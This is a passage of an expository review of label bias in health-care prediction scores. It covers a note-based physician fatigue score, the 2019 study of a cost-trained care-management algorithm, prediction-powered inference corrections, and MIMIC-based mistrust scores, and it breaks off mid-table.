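E means the average, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule applies to any kind of text, and it makes the score gap equal to the label gap. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) uses "multiaccuracy" to mean that a score is right on average, or nearly so, in every group. Calibration within groups is stricter because it requires the score to be right at every score level.

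*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that the best possible score that uses both the features and the group also meets the stricter standard. The paper shows that any other score's calibration error is at most a constant times the square root of the accuracy it loses relative to that best score.

Because of the square root, a noticeable calibration error can accompany a tiny loss of accuracy. In the example, the score that does not use R is about 0.06 too high for one group and 0.06 too low for the other. Adding R would lower the mean squared error only from 0.754 to 0.750, or about half a percent. The square root of that difference is 0.062, almost equal to the calibration error. A developer who compared the two models on accuracy alone would see little reason to prefer the one that uses R.

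Models are often close to calibrated within each group even when group membership is not an input. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether each of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group variable made the score only slightly less calibrated by race and sex. They expect this result when the model is flexible enough, the training data are plentiful and the other features roughly reveal the group. In their experiments, calibration got worse as they removed features. The fatigue model is simple and uses 27 summary measures of the text, so it probably has little information about race with which to correct its scores. A richer model that could infer a patient's race from the note might correct them without being given the race field.

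Like the invented pain score, a calibrated fatigue score can still hide a real difference. In the example, that difference is half a point if doctors are more fatigued with one group. Liu and colleagues warn that calibration is a suitable fairness standard only where we would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair given enough data. There is often no reason to expect that with a proxy label.

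### Real gaps can disappear

The opposite error is also possible, where the label differs between groups but the score barely does. If the example has no patient term and workload averages 0.5 higher when R = 1, the weight is about 0.26, so a label gap of 0.5 becomes a score gap of 0.13. If the noise variance then rises from 2 to 30, the weight falls to 0.033 and the score gap to less than 0.02.

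In this simple setting, the share of the label gap that remains in the score equals the share of the label's variance that the model explains. For a model with an AUC of 60.1%, that share is about 3%. With a score this weak, a real difference in workload could easily produce only a small score gap, so a small gap would be poor evidence that the label was equal between the groups.

A more accurate model can fail in the same way if it lacks the right feature. In *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025), Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues simulated an outcome by adding ten independent predictors and some noise. They trained one model on nine of the predictors and measured how its predictions changed with the tenth. The outcome's true slope on the tenth predictor was 1, but the slope estimated from the predictions was near zero, even though the model predicted the outcome well overall. A note-based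 score could miss a difference between groups in the same way if doctors never wrote down what produced it.

### Scores as variables in later regressions

The fatigue score is the outcome in the regression on race and an explanatory variable in the regression on heart tests. Scientists in many fields now use predictions in place of measurements, and statisticians have identified many of the problems this can cause.

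Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn that treating AI measurements as error-free can cause substantial bias even when they are more than 90% accurate. As an invented example, suppose that doctors were distracted in 20% of visits in each of two groups, and that a model's flags for distraction are right 90% of the time in both. In group A, all the errors are missed cases, so the model flags 10% of visits. In group B, all the errors are false alarms, so it flags 30%. The flag rates differ by 20 percentage points even though the true rates are the same.

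Salerno and colleagues found smaller errors of this kind in Florida's voter records. They assigned each voter the most likely race for their surname and then estimated turnout by race. The assignments to "other race" were 96% accurate, but estimated turnout for that group was 1.7 percentage points too low. In health data, they compared obesity defined by body mass index with obesity defined by a body-fat scan. The two measures correlate strongly, but they gave different estimates of how obesity varies with age, sex and race, and some of the estimates differed in sign.

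Different problems arise when the score is an explanatory variable. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, analysed cases in which both measurement error and sampling error matter. They found that the usual confidence intervals have the right width but are centred on the wrong value. One application estimated how remote work related to wages, using job advertisements that a highly accurate classifier had labelled as remote or not. Most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

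The fatigue gap for Black patients is 0.0112, with a standard error of 0.001. The standard error describes how precisely the notes determine the difference in average scores, but it does not account for the difference between the score and fatigue itself. More notes would therefore narrow the confidence interval without bringing it closer to the concept gap.

### Correcting a gap with a reference sample

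To find the concept gap, researchers need to measure the target concept directly, and they can do this for a random subsample of notes. The direct measurement is called the reference, or the gold-standard label. The simplest method would be to compare the average reference in the two groups and ignore the score. Prediction-powered inference also uses the scores on all the other notes, which can make the estimate more precise. For each group,

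corrected average = average score on all notes + average of (reference − score) in the subsample.

The second term estimates how far off the score is on average. Suppose the score gap is 0.12, and the reference is on average 0.08 below the score in one group and 0.02 above it in the other. The average scores in this table are invented to match these numbers.

| | Group with R = 1 | Group with R = 0 | Gap |
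|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all notes | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Average of reference minus score | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Corrected average | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Most of the score gap was error, and a gap of 0.02 remains.

Each group needs its own correction. If researchers pooled two equal subsamples, the average correction would be −0.03. Subtracting 0.03 from both groups gives 0.53 and 0.41, so the gap is still 0.12. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, derives this result for experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one, and the algebra is the same for any two groups. The remaining bias is the difference between the two groups' average errors, here 0.10, and a larger reference sample does not reduce it. Mozer notes that prediction-powered inference uses the same formula as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians developed in the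 1970s. They routinely estimate subgroups separately, but she finds advice to do so largely absent from the newer literature.

With a separate correction for each group, a bad score makes the result less precise but does not bias it. The uncertainty comes mostly from the spread of the differences between reference and score. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each group has 400 reference notes, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.028. A corrected gap of 0.02 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.08, which is compatible with no gap but rules out a gap of 0.12.

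A study of fatigue would probably need more notes than that. Researchers who ignored the score would need about 1,000 reference notes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of an eighth of a standard deviation in the reference. Using a score that predicts fatigue poorly would reduce that number only slightly.

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions with controls. Its central requirement, set out in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), is that every document has a known chance, above zero, of receiving an expert label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give a formula that covers both methods. Each note gets an adjusted outcome:

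adjusted outcome = prediction + (reference − prediction) / chance of selection,

where the second term applies only to the notes in the reference sample. Suppose that a note has a score of 0.56, that its reference value would be 0.48, and that its chance of selection is 10%. If researchers select it, the adjusted outcome is 0.56 − 0.08/0.10 = −0.24. If they do not, it stays at 0.56. Neither figure makes sense as a measure of one doctor's fatigue, but the average over the random selection is 0.1 × (−0.24) + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.48, which is the reference value. Researchers can then regress the adjusted outcomes on race, with controls for the complaint, the time and the doctor, just as Hsu and colleagues did with the raw scores. In the full method, the prediction comes from a second model that learns from the reference sample how the score and the control variables relate to the reference.

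Notes by the same doctor are not independent, and researchers might find it easier to measure fatigue for whole shifts than for scattered notes. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals for samples drawn in clusters like these. The method runs the regression with predictions on the large sample. It then runs the regression on the smaller sample twice, with true values and with predictions, and corrects the first result by adding the true-value result minus the prediction result. It also works when the predicted quantity is an explanatory variable, so it could apply to the regression of testing yield on fatigue.

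Correction removes bias but adds random error, sometimes enough to increase the total error. Wang and Li had three language models label texts in three datasets and compared regressions on these labels with regressions on human labels. For a set of 4,271 protest events, 450 of which had human labels, the uncorrected estimates had a smaller total error than the corrected ones for all three models. But without a reference sample, a researcher cannot know whether the bias is small enough to ignore, and assuming so is risky when a racial gap might consist entirely of bias.

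### What could serve as a reference for fatigue

Nobody can now measure how tired the doctors in the fatigue study were when they wrote their notes. To estimate corrections, a hospital would have to score new notes and measure fatigue in a random sample of the same visits. Those corrections might not apply to the old notes, because writing habits and software have changed.

The simplest measure of fatigue is a questionnaire. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* reports fatigue, sleepiness and mood scores from the morning and evening of 38 twelve-hour shifts by five intensive-care physicians. The physicians' average evening fatigue scores ranged from 10.8 to 30.6, but the average change over a shift was at most 2.5 points in either direction, and one physician's fatigue fell on average. A study of notes would therefore need to compare each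 doctor with herself and use many ratings to detect changes within a shift.

Missing ratings could also ruin the sample. If the most tired doctors skip the questionnaire, the chance of having a reference depends on fatigue itself, and the researchers no longer know that chance. A wearable device takes less effort from the doctor. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Applying a Smartwatch to Predict Work-related Fatigue for Emergency Healthcare Professionals*, collected smartwatch data from physicians, nurses and nurse practitioners in an emergency department and trained models to predict their fatigue. But such a prediction is also a score learned from a label, so it would need to be checked against a reference before it could serve as one.

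Morning and evening ratings also cannot show a difference between two patients whom the same doctor sees an hour apart. Hsu and colleagues count reduced attention to particular patients as fatigue, and testing for it requires measuring each visit. Observers or recordings could show how long the doctor spent with the patient, which questions she asked and which body parts she examined. Researchers would have to compare these with what the patient's condition required, since a sprained ankle needs fewer questions than chest pain.

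Visit raters should not know the patient's race if possible, for example by working from transcripts without identifying details. The correction moves the score towards the reference, so if raters judge the same behaviour differently depending on the patient's race, the corrected gap will include their bias.

All of these measures contain some error, but some recent methods do not need a perfect reference. Egami and Shin combine three or more imperfect measurements of a category, such as "tired" or "rested", and assume that the measurements' errors are independent given the true category and certain observed features of the text. In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) address the case where the prediction is an explanatory variable. They make several measurements from separate parts of the data and use each to correct for noise in the others. Their method also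 needs independent errors, and it treats the model's average output as the truth, so it removes random variation but not the model's consistent mistakes.

Measures of fatigue with independent errors are hard to find. A questionnaire, a smartwatch and a clinical note might come close, because their errors have different causes. Three language models scoring the same note probably would not, because a routine case described in stock phrases could raise all three scores at once.

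## The 2019 care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) reported that a widely used US commercial health score was biased against Black patients. The score predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But hospitals were using it to find patients with the greatest medical needs, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The score used insurance claims rather than clinical notes, but the same problem can affect any score trained on a proxy label. Ziad Obermeyer, the first author, also co-wrote the fatigue study.

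### Who got extra help

Care-management programs give patients with complex medical needs extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers must choose who gets a place. They usually assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software to predict who those patients are. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier summary of the same research, gives a figure of over 70 million for this algorithm alone.

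The hospital in the study scored its patients during each enrollment period. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information about them to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm scored each patient using a year of their insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The algorithm was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

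Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and the patients' insurance claims and medical records, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of whom had insurance. They coded recorded race in nearly the same way as the fatigue study.

### Costs matched but illness did not

The average score was slightly higher for Black patients than for White patients.

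| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training label: medical cost | $7,540 | $8,442 | +$902 |
| Score, as a percentile | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 | +0.70 |

Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, than White patients, but cost only 12% more. Someone who looked for bias by comparing average scores would have found a small gap in Black patients' favor, in line with their higher costs.

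Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared patients who had the same score. For an outcome Y, they asked whether

E(Y | score, Black) = E(Y | score, White).

This standard is looser than calibration within groups because the two groups must match each other but need not match the score's prediction.

The score nearly passed when Y was the next year's cost. Black patients' costs were 3% higher than White patients' at the median score ($5,147 versus $4,995) and 4% higher in the top 5% of scores ($35,541 versus $34,059).

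The score understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified for care management, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

Counts of conditions depend on doctors recording diagnoses, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that the blood pressure difference corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c difference to a 30% difference.

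The program was meant to improve the health of patients with high scores, so it could have distorted these comparisons. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large distortion, and only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled.

### Why equally sick patients cost less

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific conditions constant instead of the number, the difference was $1,144.

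Black patients were sicker on average, which raised their costs, but they received less care than equally sick White patients, which offset part of the increase. If the two effects simply add, the extra illness alone would have made Black patients' average cost about $2,700 higher than White patients', and the lower spending reduced that difference to $902.

When less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, an accurate forecast of cost is a biased forecast of illness. Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a White patient's yearly cost and $2,400 to a Black patient's. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $12,000, so a perfect forecast gives them the same score. A Black patient with four conditions costs $9,600 and ranks below the White patient who is equally sick. More data or a better model would make the scores match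 this biased ranking more closely.

Insured patients can still face obstacles to care. Poorer patients may live far from a clinic, lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination, doctors' beliefs about patients, or patients' distrust of the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White primary care providers. Those with a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care.

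The study did not measure how much each of these causes contributed, but the pattern of visits and spending is consistent with Black patients getting care late. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for dialysis.

### How many places were at stake

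Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To estimate what the share would be without the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy in both groups. The swaps raised the Black share to 46.5%.

That figure measures the size of the disparity, and a repaired algorithm would probably not reach it. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm must predict. It also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never got a place. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of the patients with the top 3% of scores.

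Doctors had a chance to correct the score, because they decided whether to enroll patients below the automatic threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with several simulated groups of the same size.

| How patients get a place | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
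| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues seem to overstate the effect when they conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% has a P value of 0.83 in their own test, so chance could easily account for it. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than patients drawn at random from the same score bands. Eligibility rules that the simulations leave out, such as the exclusion of nursing home residents, may explain some of this.

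### Training the same model on other labels

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same training method and the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the coming year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

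| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group. The group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, but its share of avoidable costs, which a care-management program has the best chance of saving, hardly changed.

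This weakens the business case for the original label. Predicting total cost seemed reasonable because the programs aim partly to save money, and it was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programs save money mostly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget might do better with avoidable cost as the label.

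*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* attributes the bias to the choice to predict cost, not to measurement error. Insurers record costs accurately, but predicting cost serves the private interests of hospitals and insurers better than the public interest in health.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The remaining excess may be partly due to the index still including cost.

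Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias can be fixed without new statistical methods to remove the influence of race. Adebamowo and colleagues go further and argue that a fairness adjustment made after choosing the proxy cannot repair a wrong target. As a second example of a better label helping, they cite Pierson and colleagues, who trained a model to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients felt, instead of the severity grade a radiologist would assign. The new measure captured much more of the racial disparity in pain than the standard grades.

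A new label can also be distorted. A chronic condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, and Adebamowo and colleagues warn that a missing diagnosis may mean nobody ran the test. If Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed, the real gap in illness was larger than the recorded one, and a model trained to predict recorded conditions would still score Black patients too low. The blood tests support the direction of the finding, but they too exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

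### After publication

The published study did not name the algorithm or its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted. But New York State's health and financial services departments wrote to the developer on the day the study came out, according to *Unabashed Bias* (2021). Senator Ron Wyden identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, at a hearing in February 2024, according to the official record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026).

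It is harder to tell how far practice has changed. In his written testimony for that hearing, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms from the research remained in use. He told the senators it was unclear whether this one was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. He also said that many developers sell predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs", and he asked public programs not to accept such claims. In his view, the same bias affects poor, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need.

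The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) turns the study's approach into a procedure for other organizations. An organization first defines what information an ideal algorithm would provide, then looks at what its actual algorithm predicts. McNemar reported in *4 Strategies for Addressing, Avoiding AI Algorithmic Bias in Healthcare* that the center had worked with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and had found biased algorithms throughout the industry.

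Researchers still use the test that the 2019 score passed. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of Medicaid patients, checked its cost predictions for bias by comparing predicted and observed costs for each racial group. That is the right check for a cost forecast, but it would not reveal racial bias if a health plan used the forecast to decide who needed care.

A related problem arises in Medicare, which pays private insurers according to algorithms that predict what each member will cost, so low past spending on a group can lead to low future payments for its care. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, tested two ways of raising payments to fairer levels and found that neither made the predictions worse overall. One adjusts the formula's output. The other changes the payments for particular health conditions,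 and they expect it to bring wider benefits. They caution that changes to algorithms cannot eliminate health disparities on their own.

### Reanalyses of the cost data

Obermeyer and colleagues could not release the hospital's records, so they published a synthetic dataset in which patients' characteristics are related in roughly the same way as in the real data. Other researchers have used it to study label bias, but their results cannot independently confirm the 2019 finding because the synthetic data were designed to reproduce it. The manufacturer's analysis of 3.7 million patients comes closer to a replication.

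Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used the synthetic data to test the effect of adding race to a cost model's inputs. Without race, the model did not match costs across the groups, unlike the commercial score. At the 55th percentile, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. A developer might add race to fix this calibration problem. Doing so evened out the costs but widened the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score.

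Including race made the model better at predicting cost because Black patients cost less than White patients with the same diagnoses. The model therefore gave Black patients lower scores, although they were no healthier, which made the scores a worse measure of illness.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out a general condition for when an extra input does this kind of damage. Suppose a model already reads a set of features X, and a developer is considering another feature Z. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, then leaving Z out gives a smaller average squared error on the true outcome whenever

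E[Cov(true outcome, Z | X)] and E[Cov(proxy, Z | X)]

have opposite signs, or the first is zero. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The condition concerns patients who are alike on X. If a higher Z goes with a higher value of the proxy among such patients, but with a lower value of the true outcome, then Z moves the prediction in the wrong direction.

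Race plausibly meets this condition in the cost data. Let Z be 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients, and let X be the patient's diagnoses. Given X, Black patients have lower costs, so Z has a negative covariance with the proxy. If they are at least as likely to be ill the following year, Z's covariance with illness is zero or positive, and the model should not use race as an input. Past spending could be harmful in the same way, because when two patients have the same diagnoses, the one with higher past bills may just have better access to care.

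Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea by training two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available variables, and the other used 128 variables about current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. They then compared how well the models found patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients, and enrolled more Black patients, at every program size they tried. The test does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping past costs and how much from dropping race, age or sex. Still, it suggests that a hospital with no label except cost can reduce the harm by choosing the inputs carefully.

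All of these analyses compare cost with a measure of illness that the researchers already trust. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method meant to detect a bad label from a small sample before anyone trains the final model. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The method trains the network on one group of patients at a time, plots how the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows, and uses the curve's shape to estimate how much data the network needs to learn that group's patterns. The result, AEq, is the base-2 logarithm of that sample size, so a higher value means the group is harder to learn.

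To check a label, Gulamali and colleagues compare the AEq of Black and White patients whom the label puts in the same category. If a label means the same thing in both groups, the high-risk patients in each should be alike and have similar AEq values. In a sample of 1,024 patients from the cost data, half of them Black, the high-risk groups differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52) when total cost was the label, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4 between the estimated sample sizes. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Chronic conditions were therefore the better label by AEquity, as they were in the 2019 study. Among low-risk patients, the differences were significant for all three labels but smallest for chronic conditions.

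The result is useful for such a small sample, but the test was easy because the candidate labels already included a good one and the right answer was known in advance. AEq also measures how hard a group is to learn, which is different from how sick its members are. Two equally sick groups could differ in AEq because they have different mixtures of diseases. If one group were sicker in a very uniform way, the two groups' AEq values might be almost the same.

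The values also have no absolute scale, so AEquity can only rank labels against one another. Gulamali and colleagues also applied it to deaths in a national health survey, comparing several follow-up periods. The difference between Black and White participants was smallest for death within five years, at 0.60, compared with 1.00 for death within one year. Five-year mortality was therefore the preferred label, even though its difference was larger than that of the label rejected in the cost data. Gulamali and colleagues say that AEq values depend on the model and the task, and that the method cannot identify the cause of a difference on its own.

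### How the fatigue score differs

The cost score predicted cost accurately in both groups, but cost was the wrong label for the algorithm's purpose. With the fatigue score, the gap between score and label differs by group, and it is unknown whether that difference is an error.

An audit that compared each score with its label would therefore clear the cost score and flag the fatigue score. It would miss that the cost score ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients, which Obermeyer and colleagues could check against diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. Hsu and colleagues had no such reference for fatigue, so nobody can say whether the audit would be right to flag that score.

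Departing from the label can even improve a score. If the cost score had overestimated Black patients' costs, it would have failed the cost test but come closer to their actual need for care. Among the models that Mhasawade and colleagues trained, the one that matched cost less closely had the smaller gap in illness. The fatigue score's departure from workload could also be an improvement, but the cost study gives no reason to assume so.

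Cost is partly a consequence of illness, the condition it stands in for, while workload is a cause of fatigue. Mhasawade and colleagues give a different criterion for each kind of proxy. A proxy that is a consequence is unbiased if, among people with the same true condition, it does not depend on their group. Cost fails this test because Black patients have lower costs than equally sick White patients. A proxy that is a cause is unbiased if, among people with the same proxy value, the true condition does not depend on their group. Workload meets this criterion only if doctors who have worked the same number of days are equally fatigued, in the broad sense that includes inattention, whether they are seeing Black, Hispanic or White patients.

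The dispute is over whether doctors are equally attentive to all of these patients. If they are, workload is an unbiased proxy, the racial gap in the fatigue score is an error, and adding race to the model's inputs would be a sensible way to correct it. If doctors are less attentive to Black and Hispanic patients, workload doesn't capture that difference, and adding race would remove the evidence of it.

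## Mistrust scores built from intensive-care records

Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, tried to measure how much intensive-care patients mistrusted the people treating them. Earlier studies had found that minority patients in the United States often receive more aggressive treatment at the end of life. Boag and colleagues suspected that mistrust was partly responsible, because a family that doubts the hospital's motives may reject a recommendation to stop treatment.

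Nobody had asked the patients in MIMIC whether they trusted their doctors, so the researchers built three substitute measures from the records. One of these scores did not detectably differ between Black and White patients, although its training label differed sharply. The fatigue score showed the reverse pattern.

### Three measures of mistrust

The data cover 48,273 hospital admissions with at least 12 hours in intensive care. For two of the measures, the labels come from the notes, but the model's inputs are 620 yes-or-no items that staff recorded in the patient's chart. The items cover restraints, agitation, pain, family meetings, patient education and whether the patient had a healthcare proxy (a person who makes decisions if the patient cannot).

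The first model's label is noncompliance. The researchers searched the notes for signs that a patient had refused treatment or ignored medical advice, which they regard as open mistrust. *Modeling Mistrust in End-of-Life Care* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper from the same project, describes a search for the word "noncompliant", which found 464 admissions, just under 1% of the total.

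The second model uses autopsy as its label. A family has a reason to want an autopsy if it suspects a medical mistake, and may decline one if it trusts the doctors.

Both models are logistic regressions with an L1 penalty. Fitting one means minimizing

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₆₂₀|),

where the w's are the weights of the items and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks every weight and sets many of them to exactly zero. Without it, a model with 620 items and only 464 noncompliant admissions could easily fit accidents in the data. The mistrust score is the model's predicted probability of the label.

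The table lists the items with the largest positive and negative weights. The last column shows how the predicted odds change when an item is present and the others stay the same.

| Label | Chart item | Weight | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance | Alert | −1.016 | −64% |
| | Agitated (Riker scale) | +0.701 | +102% |
| | No pain | −0.543 | −42% |
| | Alert and calm (Richmond scale) | −0.360 | −30% |
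| | Not ready for education | +0.254 | +29% |
| | Moderate to severe pain | +0.217 | +24% |
| Autopsy | No pain present | −0.269 | −24% |
| | Healthcare proxy is the spokesperson | −0.227 | −20% |
| | Family talked to a doctor | −0.118 | −11% |
| | Restraints reapplied | +0.115 | +12% |
| | Soft limb restraints | +0.098 | +10% |
| | Knows who and where they are, and the date | +0.036 | +4% |

Boag and colleagues think these weights match the intuition that calm, pain-free patients with good communication trust their doctors more. Neither paper reports how accurately the models predict their own labels.

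For the third measure, which needs no label, the researchers joined all the notes from a stay, scored them with a general-purpose sentiment tool called Pattern, and reversed the sign so that more negative notes meant more mistrust. *Sentiment Measured in Hospital Discharge Notes Is Associated with Readmission* (McCoy, Castro and colleagues, 2015) explains how Pattern works. The tool has a list of nearly 3,000 words, each with a value between −1 (negative) and +1 (positive). It reverses a word's value after a negation, adjusts it for words such as "very", ignores words not on the list and averages the rest. A note with one word at +0.6, one at −0.2 and forty unlisted words would score +0.2.

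Such a tool can make unexpected errors on medical records. Pattern initially treated the colon and bracket before a de-identified date as a sad face, so even positive notes could be scored as negative. The researchers fixed this by changing how they split the text into words.

### Scores for Black and White patients

To study the end of life, Boag and colleagues selected patients who died in the hospital or left for a hospice or a skilled nursing facility. This group had 1,214 Black and 9,987 White patients. The median Black patient scored higher than the median White patient on the noncompliance measure (p = 0.003) and on negative sentiment (p = 0.007). Scores on the autopsy measure did not differ significantly (p = 0.13), although the autopsy rate was 38.5% for Black patients and 24.3% for White patients.

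These comparisons do not control for any other variables. The Black patients were younger than the White patients (about 71, compared with 78), and a larger share were women (60%, compared with 50%). Either difference could affect how alert, agitated or uncomfortable patients were.

The p-values also don't measure the size of the gaps, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate. The shorter paper gives sentiment results for 1,164 Black and 9,629 White patients. If all three comparisons used these patients and the scores roughly follow bell curves, the gap is about 0.09 standard deviations for noncompliance, 0.08 for negative sentiment and 0.05 for autopsy. All three are smaller than the estimated gap in fatigue scores between notes about Black and White patients.

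It is unclear whether the noncompliance score gap comes with a label gap, because neither paper gives the rate of noncompliance by race.

### Why the autopsy gap nearly vanished

A weak model shrinks differences between groups, as the invented workload example showed. If the chart items explain 2% of the variation in autopsies, then in the simplest case the 14.2-point label gap becomes a score gap of 0.3 points. The scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the gap would be about 0.05 standard deviations. With this many patients, a p-value near 0.13 would be typical. The L1 penalty would shrink the gap further.

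A p-value of 0.13 means that a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time if there were no true difference. This is not evidence that the groups are equal, since a poor model might produce the same result even if they really did differ. The paper does not report the direction of the gap. If Black patients scored higher, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.11 standard deviations. That range includes the estimated noncompliance gap of 0.09, so the data are not enough to conclude that race matters for one measure and not for the other.

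The autopsy rates and the autopsy scores also describe different people. Only patients who die can have an autopsy, but about two-thirds of the Black patients and three-fifths of the White patients in the end-of-life group left the hospital alive. The model scored them too. Even if it worked well for patients who died, it might not work for those who left alive.

The autopsy rates in MIMIC are surprisingly high. Physician's Weekly describes a study of US death certificates in which 7.6% of deaths from cardiovascular disease and 0.9% of deaths from cancer led to an autopsy. The MIMIC rates may therefore cover only patients whose notes discuss an autopsy, though the paper does not define the denominator.

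Black people have higher autopsy rates nationally too, according to a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study that Wu (2020) summarized in *Autopsy rates significantly higher among Black persons in the US*. But autopsy rates vary widely by cause of death, so a racial gap could partly reflect what patients died of. If so, a model that predicted autopsies perfectly would reproduce the gap without measuring mistrust.

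### Treatment gaps by race and by mistrust

Boag and colleagues next compared how long patients spent on a mechanical ventilator and on vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. They first compared Black and White patients. Then they ranked all the patients by each mistrust score and compared the highest scorers with everyone else, using the same group sizes as in the racial comparison. For ventilation, the high-scoring group had 510 patients and the other group had about 4,810.

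| Groups compared | Difference in median ventilation time | Difference in median vasopressor time |
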